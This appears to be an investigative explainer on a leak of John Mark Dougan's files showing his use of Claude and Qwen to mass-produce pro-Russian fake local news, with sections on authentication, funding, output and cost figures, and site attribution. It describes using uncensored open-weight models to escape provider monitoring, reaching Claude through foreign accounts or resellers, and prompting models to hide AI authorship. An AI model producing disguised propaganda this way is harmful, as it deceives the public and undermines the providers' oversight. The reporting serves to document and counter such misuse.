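# What the November 2026 leak shows about John Mark Dougan's use of Claude and Qwen for pro-Russian propaganda

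## Who John Mark Dougan is and which campaigns he is tied to

On November 10, 2026, hackers published files from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former US marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow and makes propaganda for Russia. The files showed that he used two AI systems, Claude from the American company Anthropic and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate pro-Russian articles for readers in the United States. One instruction to the software listed the output as 43,000 articles a month, at a cost of about $23,000.

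People who study influence operations, organised efforts to sway a foreign public while hiding who is behind them, already knew Dougan well. Since late 2023, researchers and reporters had linked him to fake local news sites, which look like town or regional newspapers but have no newsroom. They relied mostly on server addresses and published texts, while the November files come from his own machines. The German newsroom Correctiv spot-checked the material. Its report, *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), lists chats, emails, photos, browser data and a simulation of the article generator, the program Dougan built to produce and publish articles in bulk with AI.

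### From Palm Beach to Moscow

Dougan, born in 1972, served in the Marine Corps from 1996 to 1998 and left as a lance corporal. Marines normally serve four years, and Grey Dynamics' *John Dougan* (2025), a profile from a private intelligence firm, takes his short service as a sign that he was discharged early. A Marine Corps spokesperson attributed his short service to conduct below the Corps' standards. Between 2005 and 2009, he spent three years as a deputy in Palm Beach County, Florida. Internal affairs investigated him eleven times, and the sheriff's office fired him for sexually harassing female colleagues. A police department in Maine then hired him and soon fired him after further harassment complaints.

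He also ran PBSOTalks, a forum where he and others anonymously posted grievances about Palm Beach officials. The county accused him of publishing the home addresses of 14,000 police officers, judges and other officials there. Dougan denied any hacking in Newsweek's *How a fugitive Florida sheriff became a Kremlin disinformation impresario* (2024), an investigation produced with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. He said he had found a flaw in the county's database and used data analysis to get around its confidentiality safeguards. While still in Florida, he invented "BadVolf", a supposed Russian hacker, and released illegally recorded phone calls under that name. He explained that if officials insisted on calling him a Russian hacker, he might as well play one.

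He already had Russian contacts by then. He says he first visited Russia in 2013, after a manager at a Russian telephone equipment company took an interest in the private exchanges he built. A photo from that February shows him with Pavel Borodin, a Kremlin official reputed to be Vladimir Putin's mentor. Dougan has given two accounts of the meeting, one that Borodin wanted a fundraising website for Russian charities and another that they discussed bringing Dougan's telephone systems to Russia.

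The FBI and local police searched Dougan's home in 2016, and he left for Russia, which granted him asylum and later citizenship. Palm Beach prosecutors charged him with extortion and wiretapping in 2017, after he had gone, although Grey Dynamics says the charges came before he left.

Dougan lived modestly in Moscow, working as an IT consultant. The leaked messages show that in July 2022 he had been waiting for three hours in the corridor of a migration centre outside the city to file for a residence permit. He needed to show 165,000 rubles in the bank, just under $2,000. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, reports that he did not have that much, and that a friend had sent him 70,000 rubles so that he could show the authorities a bank statement.

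By then his propaganda had spread much further than his income would suggest. In December 2021 he posted a YouTube video about a nonexistent American bioweapons laboratory in Ukraine. Russian officials cited the video to justify the invasion two months later. In early 2023 NewsGuard showed that the state broadcaster RT was financing war documentaries and letting others, including Dougan and the British YouTuber Mike Jones, post them on their own channels. YouTube removed most of the two men's films.

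Dougan answered in March 2023 with a 31-minute video attacking Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive. It included an aerial view of Brill's house and a recording of a phone call in which a man posed as an FBI agent. Brill has written that the real FBI traced the call to Dougan in Moscow. NewsGuard did the most to document Dougan's early work but was also one of his targets, which is a reason to look for other sources that support its findings.

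In November 2023 a NewsGuard analyst found DCWeekly, a website that presented itself as a guide to Washington politics. It carried a story claiming that the United States had bought the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, a mansion in Vero Beach, Florida. Its star reporter, "Jessica Devlin", did not exist. Researchers at Clemson University established that the site operated from Moscow, on an internet address belonging to Dougan. By the end of May 2024 NewsGuard (2024) had tied 167 sites to him.

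Dougan's relations with his Russian hosts later soured. In March 2026, after Russia's communications regulator began blocking the messaging service Telegram, he told friends in Moscow that he would start a campaign against the block. According to Lyndell, Valery Korovin, the head of the think tank Dougan worked for, replied that there was no point in moving to Russia "just to end up in prison". By then Dougan had also found other work. *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy*, by the Czech outlet Voxpot, reports from the leaked messages that he runs a Czech disinformation site that China pays for.

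### Storm-1516, CopyCop, the Center and Unit 29155

Four names recur in writing about Dougan. Two are labels that outside observers gave to the activity they saw, and the other two are names of Russian organisations.

Storm-1516 is a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories through staged videos and fake news sites. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number as a provisional name for a group that analysts have not yet fully identified, and this one stuck. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the campaign also spreads its stories through a network of influencers, sometimes to a large audience. It interfered in Germany's 2025 federal election, tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026, and has also been active in France and the United States.

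CopyCop is a narrower term, used by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future for the network of AI-written fake news sites that it attributes to Dougan. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, puts the network at more than 300 sites and names Dougan as its leader. The entry's summary is machine-written, so it is a weak source for detail.

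The Storm-1516 campaign and the CopyCop network overlap because the campaign needs places to publish its invented stories. The Vero Beach mansion story, for example, is a made-up scandal typical of Storm-1516, and a site like DCWeekly, with its fictitious reporter, made it look like a news report. But each can operate without the other. An influencer who posts a staged video straight to social media is spreading Storm-1516 material without using Dougan's sites. A slanted rewrite of an ordinary news story, one of thousands on a fake local paper, belongs to CopyCop even if it contains no staged scandal.

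Press accounts often blur the distinction between Storm-1516 and CopyCop. Hock introduces Dougan as the man considered the architect of Storm-1516, and Bernhard calls the article generator the heart of that campaign, while the OECD entry lists his AI-written sites under CopyCop. Dougan and much the same tools are therefore described under both names. The distinction matters when judging his use of Claude and Qwen, because a successful Storm-1516 video is poor evidence that anyone read the mass-produced articles.

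The Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank headed by Korovin, reportedly directed Dougan's work. Its co-founder, the ultranationalist writer Alexander Dugin, also leads the Eurasian Movement, which wants Russian dominance "from Vladivostok to Lisbon". Bernhard writes that Dougan's dealings with the Center go back to 2021, when it was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after the website and video streams. He joined a team that Korovin gathers every few weeks in an office on Bryusov Lane.

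GRU Unit 29155 is a Russian military intelligence unit responsible for sabotage and political influence operations. Its only reported link to Dougan is Yuri Khoroshenky, whose surname is also spelled Khoroshevsky. Lyndell identifies him as an officer of the unit who worked under cover as a deputy director of the Center. Hock attributes Khoroshenky's membership in the unit to earlier media reports. If the identification is right, Dougan's contacts at a nominally civilian institute included an intelligence officer.

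### Allegations, sanctions and denials before the leak

The GRU connection was public two years before the hack. On October 23, 2024, two weeks before the US presidential election, the *Washington Post* reported, citing documents, that Dougan was working with Russian military intelligence while making deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people, aimed at Kamala Harris. Grey Dynamics later named Khoroshevsky as his contact at the GRU, and Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda* described GRU-funded servers that ran AI models. These later accounts add little independent evidence for the allegation, because they appear to draw largely on the same reporting. However, American and European authorities also linked Korovin's Center to the GRU.

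In 2025 the European Union sanctioned several people it held responsible for Storm-1516, including Dougan. Such sanctions freeze a person's assets in the EU, bar them from entering it and forbid EU citizens and companies to give them funds. In December 2025 the German government summoned the Russian ambassador over the attempted interference in its federal election. The sanctions do not seem to have stopped Dougan's work in Europe. According to Voxpot, the messages about the Czech site show how those involved got around the sanctions.

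Dougan has publicly denied these ties, usually with a joke. He told NewsGuard's reporter that he had no affiliation with DCWeekly, and he has also denied any connection to the other websites. When asked about a 2025 campaign against Moldova's president, he said he had thought Moldova was a made-up country from a romance film.

Dougan spoke differently in friendlier company. The research blog gnidaproject, in *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, describes a speech he gave at a round table as sounding almost like a business pitch. He listed among his achievements more than 150 websites with "news" written by AI and a "Disinformer of the Year" award from NewsGuard. The leaked chats show a similar private reaction to the *Washington Post* article. He sent it to all his friends and wrote, "God damn, but I love that photo. Lol". He was also angry at Mike Jones, whom he suspected of leaking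 the information and considered suing.

Dougan's boasts undercut his denials, but he also has a record of claiming too much. He has said that he was Guccifer 2.0, the online persona that released stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016, but no one else has confirmed it. Since 2019 he has also claimed to hold hundreds of hours of compromising video from Jeffrey Epstein, none of which he has released. He has reason to inflate his figures because he sells his services to intelligence agencies, so the numbers in his own files need to be read as cautiously as those in his speeches.

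### Language models and who can watch their use

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in response to instructions. Examples include Claude, Qwen and Llama, which is made by the American company Meta. The text given to the model, including the instructions, is called the prompt. A person can type a prompt, but a program can also assemble one, for instance by combining a news story with fixed instructions about slant, length and style. One man can produce text in bulk because a program can send thousands of these prompts without anyone at the keyboard.

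Who can notice misuse of a model depends on where the model runs. If it runs on a provider's servers, every prompt and answer passes through them, so the provider can look for suspicious patterns and close the account. Anthropic has a team for this work. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the company describes influence operations among the misuse of Claude that it detected and disrupted, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Providers can still miss misuse, and Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable ones, without claiming they are typical.

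Anyone can download an open-weight model's "weights", the numbers set during training, and run the model on a private or rented machine. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to close. Users can also alter the model so that it stops refusing requests. The OECD entry describes CopyCop as using "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, where Meta can't monitor their use.

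Claude is available only as a hosted model, through Anthropic or cloud companies that offer it. Alibaba hosts some versions of Qwen and releases the weights of others for others to run. The name "Qwen" alone in one of Dougan's files therefore does not show whether Alibaba, another hosting company or nobody else could have seen how he used it.

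## The leaked files, how they were checked and what they say about his paymasters

Most of the evidence on how Dougan used Claude and Qwen, and much of the evidence on who paid him, comes from data that hackers took from his computers. Several people handled that data before the public saw it, and any of them could have added or removed material, so the files need the same scrutiny as evidence from any interested party.

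### How the files came out

The hackers are a pro-Ukrainian group calling itself BORSCHT, according to *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), a summary by the American news site Raw Story of Justin Ling's November 27 column in the *Toronto Star*. The group's name and allegiance don't show who its members are or how they got into Dougan's machines. Lyndell's article for The Insider links to the archive through an X account named "baldvolf". The account name looks like a joke about BadVolf, the Russian hacker Dougan invented in Florida, which suggests that whoever opened the account knew his history and wanted to mock him.

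Correctiv and The Insider saw the data before the hackers posted it on November 10. A source who wished to stay anonymous gave Correctiv access, and Bernhard does not say whether this person belonged to the group. The data came as a reconstructed desktop, which let others look through the working environment of Dougan's computers. It included chats from several messaging services, and the source told Correctiv that the material was incomplete.

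The Insider published its story in Russian on the day of the release, and Correctiv followed the next morning. Both newsrooms worked from the same dataset, so their agreement on a message's contents helps confirm that they read it correctly but not that it is genuine, since a forgery would have misled both.

A reconstructed desktop is easy for reporters to use but harder to authenticate than an original disk. An original disk carries system logs, file dates and traces of deleted material, and a forger has to keep all of these consistent. A rebuilt version contains whatever the builder chose to copy. The article generator calls for the same caution, because Correctiv describes the copy in the dataset as a simulation. Somebody therefore got it to run outside Dougan's systems and may have changed it in the process.

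### What the checks establish

Correctiv examined samples of the data and compared them with other information where it could. It also found one person who confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the files.

The hackers, or whoever supplied them, had almost certainly got into Dougan's correspondence, because someone inventing the whole archive would not have had the text of a private email. But that confirmation doesn't show that the other emails in the folder are genuine.

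Ling later added a much larger sample. He found his own conversations with Dougan in the published files, hundreds of messages going back more than three years. Because he had taken part in them, he was better placed than almost anyone to spot a changed line. Dougan's other correspondents can now check their own messages too. That is the main benefit of the hackers releasing the archive to everyone instead of to two newsrooms.

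Comparing the files with published information is a weaker test. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that a GRU officer funded Dougan, and messages from Yuri Khoroshenky in the files fit that report, but a forger who had read it could have written them to match. A match is stronger evidence when it concerns something that nobody outside the conversation could have known.

The greater worry is that someone may have added a few false items to a mostly genuine archive. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented this technique in the case of the journalist David Satter. Intruders got into his account by sending him phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Somebody then altered the stolen material, and one of the changes made ordinary reporting look like a secret influence operation. The Munk School's summary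 of *Tainted Leaks* describes Satter as a critic of Russia and says the altered documents served specific propaganda aims. The genuine material made the false material more believable. Confirmation from one correspondent, or even from Ling, would not reveal a sentence added to a chat with Khoroshenky.

There is no specific sign that this happened to Dougan's files, and some features make large-scale forgery less likely. The chats run over several years and several services, and they are full of details with no obvious use to a propagandist, such as a queue at a migration centre and the paperwork for a residence permit. This much small talk used to be very strong evidence that files were real, because nobody would have spent months inventing it. It is somewhat weaker evidence now that a language model can easily imitate a person's chat style, but invented messages would still have to seem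 genuine to readers like Ling.

BORSCHT is pro-Ukrainian and gains from publishing whatever embarrasses Dougan and Moscow, so there is reason to expect that it chose files selectively. It may also have held back files that would reveal its methods or expose a helper. This matters most for conclusions drawn from missing files. A payment document in the archive is evidence of a payment, but a month without one could mean that nobody paid Dougan, that he deleted the record or that the hackers never copied it. For the same reason, adding up the sums in the files can't establish his total income.

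In its note on where the data came from, Correctiv mentions none of the following stronger tests. Many mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages. Anyone with the complete original can check the signature against a key published by the sender's domain, and the check fails if someone has changed the signed text. Chat logs seldom carry anything comparable, so the best evidence for them would be the other party's copy or an untouched image of the disk. Hosting companies could match their invoices to the payment documents. Most cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record, which an investigator can compare with the dates and amounts in a chat.

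Based on what has come out so far, it is reasonable to treat the archive as mostly genuine. A single incriminating line deserves more caution than a pattern across months of messages, especially if nothing outside the archive supports that line.

Even a genuine message proves only that Dougan wrote it. For example, Ling reports that Dougan once told an FBI agent he would gladly send his supposed compromising material on Hillary Clinton to Kash Patel, who now directs the bureau. The offer does not show that the material exists or that Patel ever heard of it, and Dougan has a long record of advertising secrets that he never produces.

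### Khoroshenky and the biolab story

The clearest published example of someone directing Dougan is a short exchange from 2022. On May 19, Khoroshenky sent him two links and asked him to post both on his Telegram channel. One led to the channel of Tim Kirby, a host on RT and the nationalist outlet Tsargrad, and the other to Global American Review, a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Lyndell reports that Dougan posted them immediately.

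Both items concerned American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia that were supposedly doing sinister work. Dougan had already made a video on the subject in December 2021. Russian propagandists returned to the theme after the invasion began in February 2022. On March 6 the Defence Ministry said that laboratories in Poltava and Kharkiv had been destroying pathogens, and its spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, said the Pentagon feared that its secret experiments would be exposed. Within a couple of weeks far-right media in the United States were repeating the claim. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, was among the first to do so.

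The Insider says that the ministry repeated Dougan's 2021 investigation almost word for word, according to Raw Story's *Hacked chats show Kremlin-linked defector bragging Gabbard 'confirmed' his biolabs claims* (2026). The story was older than his video, so he probably did not originate it, even if the ministry took it from him. Lyndell writes that Unit 29155 had been promoting it since 2018, and the Russian original of the article, *Неуловимый Джо* (2026), says that the unit invented it. Dougan may have picked up a story already in circulation, or someone may have given it to him. The May 2022 exchange does not show which, because it took place five months after the video.

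In the exchange, Khoroshenky, who had a senior post at the Center, asked Dougan to repost two items, and Dougan did so without argument. The messages are friendly, and nothing in them concerns the fake local news sites or the wording of their articles. On their own, they aren't enough to conclude that Khoroshenky supervised everything Dougan published, but they make Dougan's claim to work independently hard to accept.

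The chats add much more about what Khoroshenky did with Dougan than about whom he served. Lyndell cites the programme of an October 2022 conference, available on the website of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, as evidence of Khoroshenky's post at the Center. If the press reports that place him in Unit 29155 were wrong, the messages would still tie Dougan to the Center, but the link to military intelligence would be weaker.

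The biolab story resurfaced four years later, on June 12, 2026, when the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released declassified slides on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The next day Dougan wrote to a contact, "You see Tulsi Gabbard confirmed my biolabs findings?" The Insider identifies the contact as his handler at the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. It calls the release Dougan's moment of triumph and says Gabbard had endorsed information from his investigation.

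The message is weak support for that last claim. American funding for a laboratory is not evidence that the laboratory made weapons, and a boast sent after the release cannot show that Gabbard's staff used Dougan's material. Gabbard had spoken about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine as early as March 2022, and has said that she was raising concerns about their security and accusing nobody of wrongdoing. The message does show that Dougan claimed credit to his FSB contact for a decision made in Washington.

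### Who paid, and for what

Hock writes that the leaked data confirm that the Center financed Dougan's activity. In 2022 and 2023, Khoroshenky regularly sent proof of payment for running the fake websites.

These documents are better evidence of a working relationship than the request to share two links, because they recur over two years and concern the websites themselves. They also show that the Center was already paying for fake sites before researchers had connected any to Dougan, since NewsGuard's analyst did not come across DCWeekly until November 2023. Unlike chat messages, payments leave records with other parties, which an investigator with legal powers could obtain.

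It is less clear where the money came from than how it was sent. Khoroshenky reportedly held positions in both the Center and the GRU, and he could have sent the proof of payment in either role. The money may have been the Center's own, or the GRU may have passed it through the Center. Ling's column also says the think tank paid Dougan, though Raw Story gives its name as the Centre for Geopolitical Analysis, presumably a slip or a different translation. American and European authorities had already traced the Center to the GRU, so it is plausible that the GRU supplied the money, but a proof of payment from Khoroshenky does not establish that.

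Dougan himself seems to have received little of the money. Lyndell writes that he did all this while "receiving virtually no money for it", which is compatible with Hock's account if the Center was mainly paying for the websites. The payment documents don't show who paid the roughly $23,000 that one of Dougan's prompts lists as the cost of a month's articles.

Lyndell adds that Dougan became "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU", which suggests that he converted funds for the agency as well as receiving its support. This makes his income harder to estimate, because money that passed through his accounts may have belonged to somebody else, and a large transfer in the files was not necessarily his pay.

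Some of his reward may not have been money. Alexei Kiristayev, the friend who helped him apply for his residence permit in July 2022, belonged to the circle around Korovin's Center, according to Bernhard. Dougan obtained Russian citizenship the following year, the Bangor Daily News (2024) reported, drawing on the *Washington Post*'s investigation. He faced 21 charges in Florida, so the right to stay in Russia may have mattered more to him than wages. The timing shows how much he depended on people connected with his employer, though it does not prove a bargain. He also became a regular guest on Russian television, which he probably valued because he likes publicity.

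### Complaints and quarrels in 2026

By 2026 he was complaining in private messages that he was broke and earned less than a delivery driver, according to *NEW LEAK REVEALS HOW AMERICAN FUGITIVE HELPED RUSSIA INTERFERE* (Uniting Now, 2026). This is a newsletter's summary of the two investigations, so it is a weak source for the exact comparison, but Lyndell also describes him as broke and his earnings as meagre.

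Dougan's complaints about money may be exaggerated, even in private. He had a reason to sound poor if he wanted more from his sponsors, and he had at least one other client, since the leaked messages also show him running a Czech site that China pays for. But he had already been short of money in 2022, when he had to borrow to satisfy the migration authorities. He was joking about it with a friend at the time and had nothing to gain by pretending.

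Dougan was also angry about the blocking of Telegram in March 2026. He called the officials responsible "stupid bastards" and the people running the communications regulator Nazis, and wrote that their policies were getting people killed. He said he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up against the censorship, and he threatened to leave for Belarus. Korovin, the head of the institute that financed him, gave his warning about ending up in prison in reply to one of these outbursts, and added that they would discuss it when they met. Lyndell reads the reply as an attempt to calm Dougan down, but Korovin was also reminding him that open protest could be punished.

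Bernhard likewise reports that the chats show Dougan repeatedly falling out with his superiors and disappointed with his new country. A forger who wanted to present him as a formidable Russian agent would have had little reason to write this. The hackers may simply have enjoyed making him look ridiculous, as the name of the X account suggests. The Russian title of Lyndell's article, "Elusive Joe", also mocks him by referring to an old joke about a cowboy whom nobody has ever caught because nobody wants him.

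He still had ties to the security services, however. In June 2026, the month of his message about Gabbard, he recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler, though according to Ling he got the date wrong. Lyndell describes him in this period as still trying to sell his services to officials who had grown tired of him. Raw Story's summary of Ling's column says he was in regular contact with both the FSB and the Russian military. Both accounts can be true, since he could have kept messaging officials regularly even if they had grown tired of him.

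Dougan habitually oversells himself, and he was often the only source for claims about his importance. The files are therefore better evidence of payments and requests, which involved other people and left records, than of how important he was.

### Denials and official reactions

Coverage of the leak contrasts its contents with Dougan's old claim that he works independently of the Russian government. Ling thinks that nobody believed Dougan and that the files now provide the "receipts".

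A general denial does little to answer files this detailed. Dougan could make a much stronger case by disputing specific messages, because he should have the originals of his own conversations. If someone had altered a chat with Khoroshenky or Korovin, he could publish his copy and point to the difference, and Korovin could do the same. Silence would be weaker evidence of whether the messages are real, because both men could have reasons to avoid discussing them even if some were false. Disputing one message would invite questions about the rest.

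Some Russian statements in the coverage predate the leak, though they look like reactions to it. On June 19, 2026, the Defence Ministry said that Gabbard's documents supported its claims about military-biological work in Ukraine, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia had been making the same point all along. Both were responding to the American release, almost five months before the hackers published anything. Their remarks show that Moscow was still using the story Khoroshenky had asked Dougan to share in 2022, but they don't help establish whether his messages are authentic.

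## How Claude and Qwen were used, and what the output and cost figures mean

Dougan's article generator steadily supplied articles to the websites that the Center paid for. Justin Ling found the program's dashboard in the files. According to Raw Story, it had produced more than 20,000 articles across 45 fake news sites. An operator can use a dashboard to start jobs, change settings and watch the totals, so Dougan seems to have run these sites together as a single system. The total of 20,000 is the best check so far on the much larger figure of 43,000 articles a month.

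### What the program did and what people did

A program can collect real news stories and pass them to a model for rewriting without anybody choosing them, but Storm-1516's invented scandals need people to think up the stories and stage the videos. The mass-produced articles probably served as background for these scandals, because a site that carries only one scandal looks suspicious, and hundreds of routine items make it look more like a newspaper.

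Dougan's standing rules called for a pro-Russian slant, and in at least one he also told the AI tools to make their text sound as if a person had written it. Obviously mechanical prose would give away a fake local news site. The rule shows that he wanted to hide his use of AI, but not that the articles passed as human work.

Somebody still had to build the program, register the sites, write the rules and pay the bills. But nobody could have edited the articles at the rate Dougan listed. Working eight hours a day, twenty days a month, he would have had about 13 seconds for each. If the articles averaged 900 words, a month's output would be nearly 39 million words, which would take about sixteen people to read full time at 240 words a minute. Any human control must therefore have come earlier, through the choice of sources and the wording of the rules, or have covered only the few stories that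 mattered to the campaign.

An odd claim in a single article could be something Moscow wanted said, but it could equally be a model's mistake that nobody read before it went online. A slant that recurs across hundreds of articles is better evidence of what Dougan asked for.

### Claude, Qwen and the division of work

The names of the two models do not show how Dougan split the work between them. He might have used the cheaper model for routine jobs, such as sorting incoming stories, and the one that wrote better for the articles. He might also have kept one as a backup, or moved from one to the other over time. These arrangements are all common in commercial software, and each would leave both names in the files.

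The version of Claude matters too, since prices differ between models by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic says that the misuse in its 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which run from the cheapest to the more expensive. Its Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, not propaganda. If Dougan's use was similar, he was working with one of the three older families, but this is a guess based on other people's behaviour and doesn't establish which version he used.

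The dates are also unclear. According to the OECD's 2025 entry, CopyCop ran on Llama 3, so it may have started using Claude and Qwen later. It may also have used them alongside Llama, because a program that can send prompts to one model can usually send them to several.

Claude was an odd choice for Dougan, who already had a private model. Every prompt went to Anthropic, which looks for influence operations and does not offer Claude in Russia, so he would have needed an account registered elsewhere or a reseller. He presumably thought Claude's writing was worth the risk.

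The number of articles produced is little evidence of how often the models refused, because it counts only the requests that succeeded. Refusals were probably rare for routine material, since rewriting a news story is a common request and a single prompt may not reveal that the result will appear in a fake newspaper. A request to invent a crime by a named politician is easier to recognise as disinformation. A large output of slanted rewrites would therefore not show that Claude or Qwen produced invented scandals as readily.

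### One article a minute

In a 30-day month, the 43,000 articles in Dougan's prompt come to 1,433 a day, or almost exactly one a minute around the clock.

The software could easily have produced one article a minute. A token, the unit in which models process text and companies charge for it, is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 900-word article takes about 1,200 tokens. A hosted model that writes 50 tokens a second would finish it in 24 seconds. Dougan could have reached one article a minute by sending requests one after another, and a program can easily send many at once.

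The rate also looks less extreme when divided among the sites. It would mean about 32 articles a day for each of the 45 sites on the dashboard, or about five a day per site if the program fed all of the 300 or more sites in the OECD entry.

Legitimate publishers now work at similar speeds. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one person produced more than 50 stories a day at the business news site Quartz, apparently with heavy use of AI. Dougan's figure is about 29 times that. An average site on his dashboard would have published less than that one person did, so the number of articles alone would not have marked a site as fake.

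The figure is therefore technically possible, but it looks more like the system's capacity than a count of what it published. One article a minute for 30 days makes 43,200, which rounds to 43,000. Someone who had set the program to produce an article every minute, or had timed it at that speed for an hour, would get this number by multiplying. Real output would vary more, because servers fail, sites go offline and there is less news at weekends. The match could still be a coincidence.

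### What 53 cents could buy

Dividing $23,000 by 43,000 gives about 53 cents an article, which is cheap for an article written by a person but expensive for one generated by a language model.

Companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The table shows costs at late-2025 list prices for an assumed request of 5,000 tokens, enough for a long news story with several pages of instructions, and an assumed article of 1,200 tokens. Newer versions may cost more or less, but the price of the Sonnet models had stayed the same since March 2024, so that row does not depend much on which version he used in those years.

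| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One article | 43,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, hosted by Alibaba | $0.40 / $1.20 | 0.3 cents | $150 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 1.1 cents | $470 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | 3.3 cents | $1,420 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | 5.5 cents | $2,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 / $75 | 16.5 cents | $7,100 |

Sonnet would have cost about 6% of the $23,000, and Dougan could have generated each article sixteen times with it before spending 53 cents. The most expensive model in the table would have cost less than a third of the $23,000. Doubling the length of both the request and the article would double every amount, but all except the last row would still be far below $23,000.

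A more elaborate process could close much of that gap. Many models can reason at length before they answer, and companies bill this hidden text as output. If Sonnet wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning each time, one pass would cost 7.8 cents. Three passes, for a draft, a review and a revision, would cost about 23 cents. Google charged 4 cents for a standard Imagen 4 image in 2025, so adding one at that price would bring the total to 27 cents, or around $11,800 a month.

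Hosting the 45 sites would cost $900, assuming $20 a month for each. Renting a powerful graphics processor to run Qwen privately would cost another $1,800, assuming $2.50 an hour. With the text and pictures, the total comes to $14,500, which leaves about $8,500. Some of this could go to a reseller's markup and to fees for moving money out of Russia, where Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in 2022. The rest would be enough to pay a few people in Moscow.

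A budget of $23,000 a month is plausible if Dougan's program used an expensive model or processed each article many times, and far too high for a simpler system. The calculation cannot show which kind he had, but it casts doubt on the common reading that he was paying AI companies $23,000 a month.

It is also possible that nobody paid the full amount. Software that tracks model use often multiplies the tokens by the list price and displays the result as a cost. Someone with a flat monthly subscription, a discount or free credits would pay less than the displayed cost. Anthropic's individual subscriptions cost at most $200 a month in 2025, and a heavy user could use tokens worth far more than that at list prices. If Dougan copied his figure from such a display, it would reflect how much he used the models more than what he spent.

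### Plan, boast or measurement

The prompt with the two figures was probably about the operation itself, because writing an article does not require the monthly budget. How to interpret the figures depends on what Dougan wanted from the answer. If he was asking how to cut his costs, he had a reason to give accurate numbers. If he wanted help designing a larger system, the numbers were more likely to be targets. If he was preparing a proposal to a sponsor, he would have wanted the output to sound impressive, as in his round-table speech.

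The two figures appear in a single prompt, and no payment for that amount has emerged to support them. People lie less to a machine than to an audience when they need a useful answer from it, but Dougan could still have believed a wrong number, for example by assuming that the program would run at full speed all month.

The dashboard's total of 20,000 articles fits poorly with these figures. At 43,000 a month, the program would have produced that many in two weeks. If the total built up over six months, the average was about 3,300 a month, or 8% of the figure in the prompt. Over a year, it would be under 1,700, or 4%. The comparison isn't decisive because the count's starting date is uncertain. The program may have run at full speed for a short time, or Dougan may have reset the counter or run other sites from another system.

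The two numbers may also count different things. The larger one could include drafts that never went online, or copies of the same story. If the program posted each story on all 45 sites, 43,000 articles would be only 956 different stories a month, or 32 a day, at a cost of about $24 each. The operation would then be producing much less content, although a search engine would still find all the copies.

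The dashboard's total is not independent evidence either. It comes from the same archive as the prompt, Dougan built the software that did the counting, and the public knows the number through Ling's column. Its one advantage over the figure in the prompt is that a program normally adds to such a total as it works, while Dougan could put any number he liked into a prompt.

His complaints about being broke are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A budget of $23,000 a month is $276,000 a year, and if he was as short of money as Lyndell describes, he can't have paid that himself. The Center might have paid it, since it had paid for the websites before. But it is harder to see why officials who had grown tired of him would keep spending that much on his software.

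The smaller output would remove most of this difficulty. At 53 cents an article, 3,300 a month would cost about $1,800, and all 20,000 on the dashboard would have cost $10,700. A sponsor who had lost interest might keep paying that much. This assumes that the cost rises and falls with the number of articles, as it does for a hosted model. If most of the $23,000 went on staff and servers, the bill would stay high when output fell, and each article would cost more.

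On this evidence, 43,000 articles a month is best treated as Dougan's estimate of what his system could produce, and $23,000 as his estimate of what that would cost. The 20,000 articles are a safer figure for what it did produce, at least on those 45 sites. That is still a lot for an operation with so few people, an average of more than 400 articles per site.

Better evidence should exist. Anthropic can see how much text an account has requested, and whoever hosted Qwen could do the same unless Dougan ran it himself. The database behind the dashboard, if the hackers copied it, should hold a timestamp for every article. The public can also check part of the claim without the archive, because news articles normally carry dates. If the program ran at full speed and published everything on the 45 sites, each should show around 32 new articles a day, including at night and at weekends.

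## What outside researchers found on the websites and in their text

Outside researchers had studied Dougan's sites for three years before the leak. They compared technical records to work out which sites had the same operator, and searched the articles for traces of the model that wrote them and the instructions it was given.

### Shared servers and certificates

In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), Recorded Future looked for unexpected overlaps between websites, such as a shared server in Moscow. It started from DCWeekly, which researchers at Clemson University had already traced to Dougan's internet address, and identified twelve connected sites, among them the Boston Times, the Miami Chronicle and the London Crier.

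A website's security certificate, which lets browsers confirm that they have reached the right site, can cover several addresses. DCWeekly's also covered a site called Clear Story and a server that counted visitors. Three American sites shared another certificate, and so did three British ones. A shared certificate is good but not conclusive evidence that sites are connected, because hosting companies sometimes put unrelated customers on the same one.

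The visitor counter is stronger evidence. The sites all used a single copy of Matomo, a free program that gives each website it tracks a number. Recorded Future's analysts sent it requests with successive numbers, and it accepted 1 to 12. Number 1 was DCWeekly, and number 12 was XposedEm, a forum with three active accounts, one of them named BadVolf after the hacker Dougan had invented in Florida. A stranger could have copied a site's tracking code, but only someone with administrator access to Matomo could have added a site under a new number.

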